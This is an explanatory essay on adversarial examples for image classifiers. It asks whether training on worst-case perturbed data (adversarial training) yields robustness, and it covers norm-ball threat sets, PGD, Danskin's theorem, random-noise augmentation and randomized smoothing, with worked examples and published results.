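# Does training on worst-case perturbed data make a model adversarially robust?

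## The claim, the terms it uses and the premises it rests on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda and gave it to GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. They raised or lowered the photograph's colour values by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. To choose the direction of each change, they used the network's gradient, which measures how its error responds to a small change in each value. The two photographs look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence.

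One obvious remedy is to add such pictures to the training data with their correct labels. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, calls this a brute-force solution, in which one generates many adversarial examples and trains the model not to misclassify any of them. The most demanding version trains the model on the most damaging alteration of each picture that a search can find within stated limits. We must specify which alterations count before we can say whether a model trained this way resists attack on pictures it has never seen.

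### What an attacker may change

The perturbation set of an input, also called the threat set, is the set of all changed versions of that input that an attacker is allowed to use. For a photograph, it might contain every rotation of up to 30 degrees, or every picture whose pixel values are close to the original's. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues note in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the right choice depends on the domain. Most research defines the set by distance, so it needs a way to measure how far apart two pictures are.

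To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Subtracting the original from the altered picture leaves a list of changes, $v$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula for its size:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

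Setting $p$ to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. As $p$ grows, the largest change comes to dominate the sum, and the limit is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 measure, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many pixels changed. Suppose three pixels of a greyscale picture change, by +2/255, −3/255 and +6/255, and the rest stay the same.

| Measure | How to compute it | Size of the three-pixel change |
|---|---|---|
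| ℓ0 | Count the changed pixels | 3 |
| ℓ1 | Add up the sizes of the changes | 11/255 ≈ 0.043 |
| ℓ2 | Square the changes, add them, take the root | √(4 + 9 + 36)/255 = 7/255 ≈ 0.027 |
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest single change | 6/255 ≈ 0.024 |

A norm ball is the perturbation set of all inputs within a given distance of the original. That distance is the radius, written ε. The three-pixel change above lies inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and outside one of radius 4/255.

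Balls in different norms permit different attacks. An ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every pixel value slightly, while an ℓ2 ball limits the total size of the change but lets the attacker concentrate it in one place. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the radius of 0.5 that researchers commonly use for pictures of that size. Moving one value by 0.5 stays within that ℓ2 radius but is about sixteen times an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, so neither ball contains the other. Carlini and Wagner say that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to name a best one.

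Most of the literature uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST has small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small colour pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The usual radii are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020), uses these radii. They are still standard, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 robust models from the leaderboard at these settings and at 8/255 on the related CIFAR-100.

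For MNIST the usual ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. It is larger because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, an MNIST pixel is in effect either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digit after changes that would ruin a photograph.

### Ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model gives the right label to every member of its perturbation set. When that set is a norm ball around the input, it includes the unperturbed input itself, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

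Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly. A norm ball holds far too many pictures to try one by one, and Croce and colleagues note that for norm balls the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that computer scientists know no fast general method for it. In practice, researchers run an attack, a program that searches for a misclassified member of the set, and count the correctly classified inputs on which the attack fails. They usually give the attack full knowledge of the model, including its internal numbers. If a model classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly and the attack then finds a damaging version of 35 of those, robust accuracy on that test is at most 55%. A better attack might lower that bound further. Certified robustness is robustness that someone has proved for every member of the set, so it gives a lower bound, which is often far below the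 true value if the model's training did not prepare it for the proof.

### Two training objectives

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the many internal numbers that determine its output, which go by the single symbol $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network's output on input $x$ fits the label $y$. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A network that gives the correct label 90% has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.3. Ordinary training on $n$ labelled examples looks for

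$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

or, in words, the parameters for which the average loss over the training examples is lowest. Altered pictures appear nowhere in this formula. Lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (2018), conclude that the existence of adversarial examples should surprise nobody, since ordinary training never set out to prevent them.

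Data augmentation is the practice of adding altered copies of the training inputs under the original labels. For pictures, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, list random flips, rotations and crops as the common kinds. Drawing the copies at random from the perturbation set is random augmentation, and it minimises the average loss over the set. Worst-case augmentation puts a maximum where random augmentation has an average. Writing $S(x_i)$ for the perturbation set of the $i$-th training input, it looks for

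$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in S(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Working from the inside out, we find the allowed version of each training input on which the network's loss is highest, average these losses over the training examples, and choose the parameters that minimize this average. The label $y_i$ is the same for every allowed version of an input.

Suppose an input's perturbation set has three members, the original with a loss of 0.1 and two altered versions with losses of 0.2 and 3.0. Ordinary training tries to reduce the original's loss of 0.1. Random augmentation that chooses each member with equal probability tries to reduce the average loss, 1.1. Worst-case augmentation tries to reduce the largest loss, 3.0. If an update lowers that loss to 0.15 and leaves the other two unchanged, the version with a loss of 0.2 becomes the new target.

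Danskin's theorem suggests a way to minimize the worst-case loss, even though the worst-case inputs change whenever the parameters do. For sufficiently smooth functions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the plain loss at the input where the maximum occurs. Training can therefore alternate between searching for the highest-loss input in each set, with the parameters fixed, and taking an ordinary training step on the inputs found. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the search finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem motivates the procedure without proving that it works.

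Papers use the terms "worst-case augmentation" and "adversarial training" loosely. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) refers to "worst-case data augmentation". *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) treats worst-case augmentation and adversarial training as the same thing, and *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (2019) describes adversarial training as an important class of data augmentation. Here, worst-case augmentation is the broader term, covering any perturbation set and any search method. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which the set is a norm ball and the search uses gradient ascent on the loss, repeated at every training step.

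### Where the idea came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and were already training on them. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the MNIST training data. They compared this to hard-negative mining, the computer vision practice of finding cases a model gets wrong and training more heavily on them. Their search for adversarial examples was slow, which limited how much anyone could train this way.

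Goodfellow and colleagues removed that obstacle a year later with a search that takes one step along the sign of the gradient. The search was fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout training, and they gave the original and altered versions of each input equal weight in the loss. They also saw that this differs from ordinary data augmentation, which adds inputs like those the model will probably receive in use, such as flipped or shifted photographs. Adversarial examples hardly ever occur naturally, but they are useful because they expose flaws in the model.

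The min-max formula came from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that looks for solutions that hold up under the worst data within stated bounds. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) wrote the objective as a sum of maxima over the training examples and updated the parameters using only the altered inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the min-max problem central to the subject and traced it to the statistician Abraham Wald. They searched for the worst perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where Goodfellow's method took one. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues called this procedure the de facto standard for training robust networks.

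Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation. On this view, worst-case perturbations augment the data in the "most confusing" and thus also "most helpful" manner. The inference from confusing to helpful is easy to miss, and it does not specify what the perturbations help with. Tsipras and colleagues were asking about ordinary accuracy, but a perturbation could be very useful for robust accuracy while leaving ordinary accuracy unchanged or lowering it.

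### The argument

Mądry and colleagues derive the claim about robustness directly from their formula. If the parameters bring the worst-case loss close to zero, the model is perfectly robust to every attack in the perturbation set. This reasoning is hard to fault mathematically, and it can be made exact for cross-entropy loss. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the network gives the correct label more than half of the probability and therefore chooses it. So if the highest loss anywhere in an input's perturbation set is below ln 2, no member of that set fools the network. Each input with a perturbation that does fool the network contributes at least ln 2 to the total worst-case loss, so the share of such inputs can be no larger than the average worst-case loss divided by ln 2. An average of 0.069 therefore guarantees a robust accuracy of roughly 90% or better.

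That guarantee holds for the inputs that went into the average, with the true maximum for each of them, and against attackers who keep to the set. Someone who has trained a network on the worst cases that a search could find, and who concludes that attackers will not fool it, is relying on five premises:

1. The inner search finds the highest-loss member of each perturbation set, or one that is nearly as bad.
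2. The network can fit what the search finds, so that training brings the loss on those inputs down to a low level.
3. Robustness on the training inputs carries over to new inputs.
4. The true label is the same for every member of the set.
5. Attackers stay within the set.

A weak inner search is the hardest of the possible failures to detect, because it does not show up in the training record. The recorded loss is only for the worst perturbation the search found. The true maximum may be much higher, so the network can look robust until someone attacks it with a better search. A network that cannot fit its worst cases is easy to detect, because its training loss stays high.

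Robustness on the training examples has to carry over to inputs the model hasn't seen. Mądry and colleagues state their objective as an average over the whole distribution of possible inputs, which nobody can compute. Training therefore uses the $n$ available examples, but an attacker will start from an image outside that set.

The premise about labels is built into the formula, which assigns $y_i$ to every member of the set whether or not that label is correct. If the set around a handwritten 3 is wide enough to include a legible 8, training pushes the network to classify that 8 as a 3, and the usual measure of robust accuracy counts the mistake as correct. Croce and colleagues explain that the customary radii are meant to be small enough to prevent this. They also concede that robustness to small changes in a norm ball is necessary but not sufficient. That caveat applies to the last premise,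 since an attacker who can tilt the camera is not limited to changing pixels by up to 8/255.

All five are matters of degree, and several depend on the size of the set, though not all in the same direction. Enlarging the set never lowers the maximum loss within it for any given parameters, and can raise it, so the network has more to fit. It can also add members whose true label differs from the original's. But a larger set includes more of the attacks that people might really try. At a radius of zero, the set contains only the original picture, so the search is trivial, no label can change, worst-case augmentation is ordinary training, and every attack that alters the picture falls outside the set.

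## Random samples and worst-case samples compared

For images, even a large random sample of a perturbation set is very unlikely to include anything close to the set's worst member. If it did, random augmentation would work as well as worst-case augmentation, and nobody would need an inner search. The reason random sampling falls short is easiest to see in a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

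### A linear classifier with 3,072 weights

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and picks a class according to whether the total, called the score, lies above or below a threshold. Take the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour picture and give each the weight 1. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of ε who wants to lower the score will lower every value by ε, so the score falls by 3,072ε. If the weights differ, the attacker moves each value against the sign of its weight, and the score shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

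$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |w \cdot v| = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, most of the changes cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε√3072, about 55ε. The attacker's shift is therefore about 55 times the standard deviation of the random shift, although both change every value by ε.

At ε = 8/255, the attacker can move the score by 96, while the random shift has a standard deviation of 1.74. If a picture's score clears the threshold by 10, only about one random draw in 200 million would push it across, but an attacker could do so by changing each value by less than 1/255. Even the largest shift among a million random draws is typically about 5 standard deviations, or 9% of what the attacker achieves. The chance that a single draw is exactly the worst-case perturbation is 1 in 2³⁰⁷².

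Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. In general, the ratio is the ℓ1 norm of the weights divided by their ℓ2 norm, which ranges from 1 to √d for d input values. If only one weight is nonzero, choosing the sign of the perturbation at random finds the worst case half the time. With 3,072 weights drawn from a normal distribution, the ratio is about 44.

Goodfellow and colleagues called training with zero-mean noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples", because the noise has zero expected effect on the score and often lowers the loss. They also ran the control experiment on MNIST, using a neural network and the one-step gradient attack with an ℓ∞ radius ε of 0.25. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with every pixel moved randomly up or down by ε, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly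 from −ε to ε. Training on the one-step attack's own examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise thus gave little or no protection even against this weak attack, though a stronger attack would raise the 17.9% figure.

### How far the linear picture carries

When we measure distance in ℓ2, the same cancellation appears as a gap in length. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) has a proof that random noise must be longer than the smallest successful attack by a factor of order √d before it regularly fools a linear classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, put numbers on this for pictures with 3,072 values. They add Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a linear classifier gets a share μ of the noisy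 copies wrong, its nearest error lies at a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, about 5.54. A classifier that survives 99% of random changes of length 5.54 thus has an error 24 times closer.

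Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the linear prediction. For one ImageNet picture, the network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the formula can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest error. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives similar bounds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, is not too sharply curved. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform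 ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) covers noise drawn uniformly from any ℓp ball.

There is evidence against taking the linear approximation literally. Many networks are piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compares how densely the linear pieces lie along different straight lines leading away from a test image. The attack direction crosses significantly more pieces than a random direction does, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial version share one linear piece. This result is compatible with the measurements by Ford and colleagues, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. But it means that the figure of 55 standard deviations applies only to the worked example and shouldn't be read as an estimate for any real network.

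Ford and colleagues also found that Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Gaussian augmentation improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. Training on random noise therefore provides some adversarial robustness, but most of its benefit is robustness to random noise.

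### How many random points a guarantee takes

In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues ask how much augmentation is needed to guarantee robustness. They measure robustness by the margin, the smallest ℓ2 distance from any training point to the decision boundary. A margin of 0.3 means that no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the prediction on any training point. They start with two classes that a linear classifier can separate, add labelled points, and consider every linear classifier that gets all the original and added points right. The guaranteed margin is the smallest margin among these classifiers. This standard is demanding because the guarantee must hold whichever of them training produces.

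Some limits hold however the extra points are chosen. In d dimensions, fewer than d + 1 added points cannot guarantee any margin. If the classifier with the largest margin is already known, d + 1 well-placed points are enough to force that margin on every classifier that fits the augmented data. Ordinary augmentation does not use that classifier and only perturbs the training points by a bounded amount. For some datasets, it then needs at least as many added points as there are training points to guarantee a margin. The proof spaces the points of one class along a parabola, far enough apart that the tangent at each point misses the perturbed copies of its neighbours. If one point has no added copy, its tangent still separates the classes but passes through the point itself, so the margin is zero.

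For random noise the numbers get much worse. Suppose every added point is a training point moved by a distance r in a random direction. Theorem 4 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, N added points guarantee a margin of no more than

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

With d = 3,072, a million added points and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), the numerator is 27.6 + 9.2 = 36.8. Dividing by 3,072 and taking the square root gives 0.11, so the guaranteed margin is at most about 11% of the noise radius r. Because of the same cancellation as in the linear example, even the furthest of the million noisy copies in any one direction extends only about a tenth of r, so a decision boundary just beyond it can still classify every copy correctly. Increasing N from a million to a trillion raises the limit only to 14%, and raising it to 50% would take about 10¹⁶⁵ points.

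Rajput and colleagues also show that much larger noise can compensate for how little of each random perturbation lies in the direction that matters. By Theorem 6, the two classes very probably remain separable as long as the noise length r stays somewhat below √(d/ln N) times the largest possible margin. Theorem 7 shows that noise of this size, with N copies of each training point, guarantees a constant fraction of that margin. N need only grow as a power of d.

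If a linear classifier could separate two classes of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, the theorem would apply to them. With N = d² (about 9.4 million) copies of each picture and noise nearly ten times as long as the best margin, it guarantees about 18% of that margin with better than 99% probability, provided an unspecified constant in the theorem isn't too large. That adds 470 billion points. Noise only as long as the best margin would need at least 7 × 10¹⁸ points for the same guarantee, which is infeasible, and even 470 billion would take a lot of computation. Noise can also be too long. In a two-point example, noise beyond roughly 15√d times the margin mixes the classes so thoroughly that no linear classifier can separate the copies.

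The results extend beyond linear classifiers to "respectful" classifiers, Rajput and colleagues' term for those that give a single label to the whole region between nearby training points of the same class. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this when the two classes are far enough apart. Nobody has shown that trained neural networks do. The paper also leaves open the case of adaptive augmentation, where methods such as adversarial training choose new points in response to the current model.

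Three of its authors took up that question for linear classifiers the same year. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, study the perceptron, an old algorithm that corrects a linear classifier one mistake at a time. They apply each correction to the worst-case version of a training point within a radius α. If no input is longer than 1 and the largest possible margin is γ, the algorithm reaches a margin of α after at most

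$$\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

corrections. For γ = 0.5 and α = 0.25 that is 25, whether the input has three values or 3,072. Pushing α up to 0.45 raises the limit to 841.

Charles and colleagues found that training on worst-case points does not by itself guarantee a large margin quickly. If each round may return any classifier that fits all the points so far, the margin can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in d. Gradient descent on the worst-case points needs only polynomially many steps, whereas on the original points it can take exponentially long as the target margin approaches the largest possible one.

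### Random noise with a vote

The strongest case for random noise comes from a method that also uses it after training. Randomized smoothing starts with Gaussian augmentation, training a network, called the base classifier, on noisy pictures under their original labels. When a new picture arrives, the method makes many noisy copies of it, runs each through the network, and returns the label that gets the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the picture to change the outcome. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change shorter than

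$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in ℓ2 can make it lose. The same formula gave the distance to a linear classifier's nearest error, with 1 − p in the role of the error rate μ. For the voting classifier it gives a distance within which there is no change of label at all.

The proof relies on the overlap between a picture's noisy copies before and after an attacker moves it. After a short move, the copies still cover much the same region, so the vote can't change much. Among all base classifiers with a vote share of p, the one that loses votes fastest is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the attack. With σ = 0.5 and a 90% vote, R is 0.64. After a move of 0.5, the winning label still has at least 61% of the votes, even in this worst case.

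This also explains why voting helps a network trained with Gaussian augmentation. Such a network may still have a thin region of errors close to a test picture. Random noise seldom lands there, so training does little to remove it, but a gradient attack can find it. An attacker who reaches the region fools the network when it classifies without a vote, but if the region takes up 2% of the noise cloud, it accounts for only 2% of the votes. The vote changes nothing for a two-class linear classifier, as Cohen and colleagues prove, because the classifier's errors fill an entire half of the space instead of a thin region.

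On ImageNet they certified the following accuracies, choosing the best of several noise levels for each radius:

| Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

On CIFAR-10, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had 77% ordinary accuracy and 42% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

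The noise is much larger than the attacks it guards against. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5. Rajput and colleagues' theorems also require noise far longer than the margin it guarantees.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because the method estimates p from a sample of votes. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per certificate, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate needs only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but at that setting the classifier abstained 12% of the time. The certificate covers only ℓ2 changes, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone can't support a guarantee for any larger set containing the ball. Changing all 150,528 values equally within an ℓ2 length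 of 0.5 moves each by only a third of 1/255, so the certificates in the table's first row provide almost no guarantee at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255.

Worst-case examples are still useful with smoothing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports training the base classifier on attacks designed against the overall vote across noisy copies of an input. This training substantially raised certified ℓ2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, beyond all earlier methods.

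### Augmentation without an inner search

Most augmentation used in practice changes images in ways quite unlike adding noise from a norm ball. MixUp blends two images and their labels, CutOut blanks out a square, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Several papers had credited these methods with better adversarial robustness, but had tested them alongside classical changes such as flips, crops and random rotations. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two groups in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each method alone and in combination, varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%, and attacked the trained networks with 100 steps of PGD.

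Used alone, MixUp and CutMix made the networks easier to attack than training without augmentation did, and CutOut made them slightly easier to attack. Classical augmentation made them much harder to attack, both alone and in combination. But these comparisons used very small perturbation radii, 1/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.1 in ℓ2, which Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose because they were just large enough to show differences. At 1/255, the CIFAR-10 networks misclassified roughly 60% to 95% of the attacked pictures. At the usual 8/255, every network misclassified more than 99%, with or without classical augmentation.

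Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, tried a compromise in which a generator trained in advance produces the adversarial perturbations. The generator is a second network that takes a picture and returns a perturbation with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, close to 8/255. They trained it to raise the loss of a classifier whose parameters they randomly reset before every pass through the data, so that the generator couldn't overfit to one model's weaknesses. They then froze the generator and used it as an ordinary augmentation step. It produces a different perturbation for each picture but doesn't adapt to the network being trained, so its perturbations aren't guaranteed to be close to that network's worst case.

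A CIFAR-10 network trained with the generator and two random augmentation methods had 92.29% ordinary accuracy, 54.62% under the one-step attack and 48.83% under PGD. An ordinarily trained network scored 4.60% and 0.43% under the same attacks. Much of the gain came from other sources, since the two random methods reached 33.58% under PGD without the generator. The generator without them reached 25.06%. Wang and colleagues also used soft labels, which assign a little probability to the wrong classes. For one random method, soft labels alone raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 6.37% to 43.48%. A gain that large from relabelling is suspicious because soft labels can make the loss harder for a gradient attack to increase, even if the network's errors remain.

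Their comparison with standard adversarial training is also odd. The PGD-trained network scored 68.00% under ten-step PGD but only 48.95% under the one-step attack. Ten steps should do at least as much damage as one at the same radius, so these figures suggest a faulty test or mismatched settings. Wang and colleagues attribute the 68% to the network's training on the same ten-step attack, but that doesn't explain why one step did more damage than ten. They report no results for AutoAttack, RobustBench's standard set of attacks, so their 48.83% may be well above the network's true robust accuracy.

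## Forms of worst-case augmentation and standard adversarial training

Standard adversarial training searches for a new worst perturbation at every step, whereas *The Power of Many* uses a frozen generator. Worst-case augmentation involves five choices: how often to search, whether to train on unperturbed inputs as well, what the loss compares the network's output with, whether each input gets its own worst case, and whether the worst case is a single point or a distribution. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the network trains only on perturbed inputs, the loss uses the true label, and the search is for a separate worst point in the norm ball around each input. Other choices still give worst-case augmentation, but a low training loss may then guarantee less.

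### Searching once or at every step

In a simple example, a linear classifier scores the input (1, 1) by multiplying each value by a weight and adding the results, and it is right if the score is positive. The attacker has an ℓ1 radius of 1.5, so the most damaging change lowers the value with the larger weight by 1.5. Training on an input adds three times that input to the weights, which is a gradient step with a learning rate of 3 on a loss equal to minus the score.

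| Stage | Weights | Score of (1, 1) | Score of (−0.5, 1) | Score of (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 1) | 4 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| After a step on (−0.5, 1) | (1.5, 4) | 5.5 | 3.25 | −0.5 |
| After a step on (1, −0.5) | (4.5, 2.5) | 7 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

The worst case is initially (−0.5, 1), which the classifier gets wrong. One training step corrects that error but puts so much weight on the second value that the classifier now misclassifies (1, −0.5), which it previously got right. A new search finds this point, and after a second step every member of the set scores at least 0.25.

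A training set fixed at the start would contain only (1, 1) and (−0.5, 1). Both have positive scores after the first step, so the model would classify both correctly while an attack still worked. A lower learning rate only delays the problem, since three steps on (−0.5, 1) at a rate of 1 lead to the same weights.

Real networks show a similar effect. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and it reached 87.3% accuracy on unperturbed images. The worst-case examples that PGD found for an ordinarily trained version of the same network lowered this only to 86.0%. Accuracy fell to 64.2% on PGD examples aimed at an independently PGD-trained copy, and to 50.0% on examples aimed at the network itself.

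Regenerating the adversarial examples during training may not make a model robust if the attacker and classifier each respond too completely to the other. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a game in which the two take turns, each making its best response to the other's last move. They prove that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium at which the classifier is robust.

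A fixed set of adversarial examples can still be useful as extra data. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that classify simulated particle collisions. Their method, CONSERVAttack, alters many collision events together while keeping each feature's distribution and the correlations between features close to the original, so that physicists' usual checks would miss the changes. For a task about the Higgs boson, they cut the training data from about 150,000 events to 5,000, trained a network, and attacked its training events once. They then trained a new network from scratch on the original and altered events together.

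Over ten runs, this raised the average area under the ROC curve (the probability that a network ranks a random signal event above a random background event) by about one percentage point. The test events were unaltered, so this is a gain in ordinary performance when data are scarce, not evidence of robustness.

Bechtle and colleagues measured robustness separately, with the full training set. They added up to ten rounds of altered events, all aimed at the initial network. The share of test events whose predicted class changed under attack fell from about 70% to between 15% and 20%. But the test attacks were also aimed at initial networks, and they did not recompute these attacks against the retrained ones. They had started with attacks that used the target network's own gradients, but switched partly because a flaw in a physics simulation would not be tailored to one network, and partly because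 it is very hard to make a network robust to attacks that use its own gradients.

### From the worst case to a training step

Danskin's theorem is the reason for taking a training step on the input that the search returns, and its full form also covers sets in which several inputs tie for the highest loss. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in one input's perturbation set. If the set is closed and bounded, and the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, then φ changes in a direction h at the rate

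$$\varphi'(\theta; h) = \max_{x^* \in M(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^*, y)$$

where M(θ) contains every member of the set that attains the highest loss. If there is only one, a small enough step against the gradient at that input lowers the worst-case loss. This is the situation at the start of the table above. A step on (−0.5, 1) at a learning rate of 1 would have raised the lowest score from −0.5 to 0.75, whereas a rate of 3 overshot and left the lowest score at −0.5.

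The argument fails when several inputs tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the gradient at any one of them still provides a descent direction. They prove that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but only assume that it falls in the opposite direction. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a gradient descent step computed at an exact maximiser raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

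The two-value classifier can behave the same way. With weights (2, 2), the inputs (−0.5, 1) and (1, −0.5) both score 1, the lowest score in the set. A gradient step on (−0.5, 1) at learning rate η raises that input's score but lowers the other's to 1 − η, so the lowest score falls however small η is. A step along the average of the two gradients raises both scores to 1 + η/8.

Latorre and colleagues propose a method that accounts for the ties. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that it uses a finite collection of adversarial examples to approximate the steepest descent direction for the full set of maximisers. On CIFAR-10, robustness initially rose faster than with PGD training, and training was more stable. PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and batch normalisation, which rescales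 values using statistics of the current batch of inputs. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this result.

Ties between maximisers do less harm when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for a linear classifier with cross-entropy loss. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the convex form of the theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. A step against a subgradient can raise φ, but a small enough one brings the parameters closer to every setting where φ is lower. Neural networks don't have this guarantee because their loss isn't convex in the parameters.

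An inexact search weakens the justification further. Suppose that at weights (3, 1) the search misses (−0.5, 1), which scores −0.5, and returns (1, −0.5), which scores 2.5. One step on that input at a learning rate of 1 changes the weights to (4, 0.5) and reduces the lowest score from −0.5 to −1.5. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, warn that a substantially suboptimal maximiser can produce a misleading gradient, and note that people usually stop the search early.

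Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region, so the theorem applies within that region. But this guarantees a lower loss only on the example found, not across the whole set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) observes that adversarial training nevertheless seems to work in practice, at least against perturbations measured in the norm used in training. The case for the procedure therefore depends on experiments and how close the search gets to the maximum.

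### What goes into the loss

Goodfellow and colleagues gave original and perturbed inputs equal weight, whereas Mądry and colleagues replaced every original with its perturbed version. Training without the originals still limits the loss on them. The norm ball around each input contains the input itself, so lowering the worst-case loss also lowers an upper bound on the ordinary loss.

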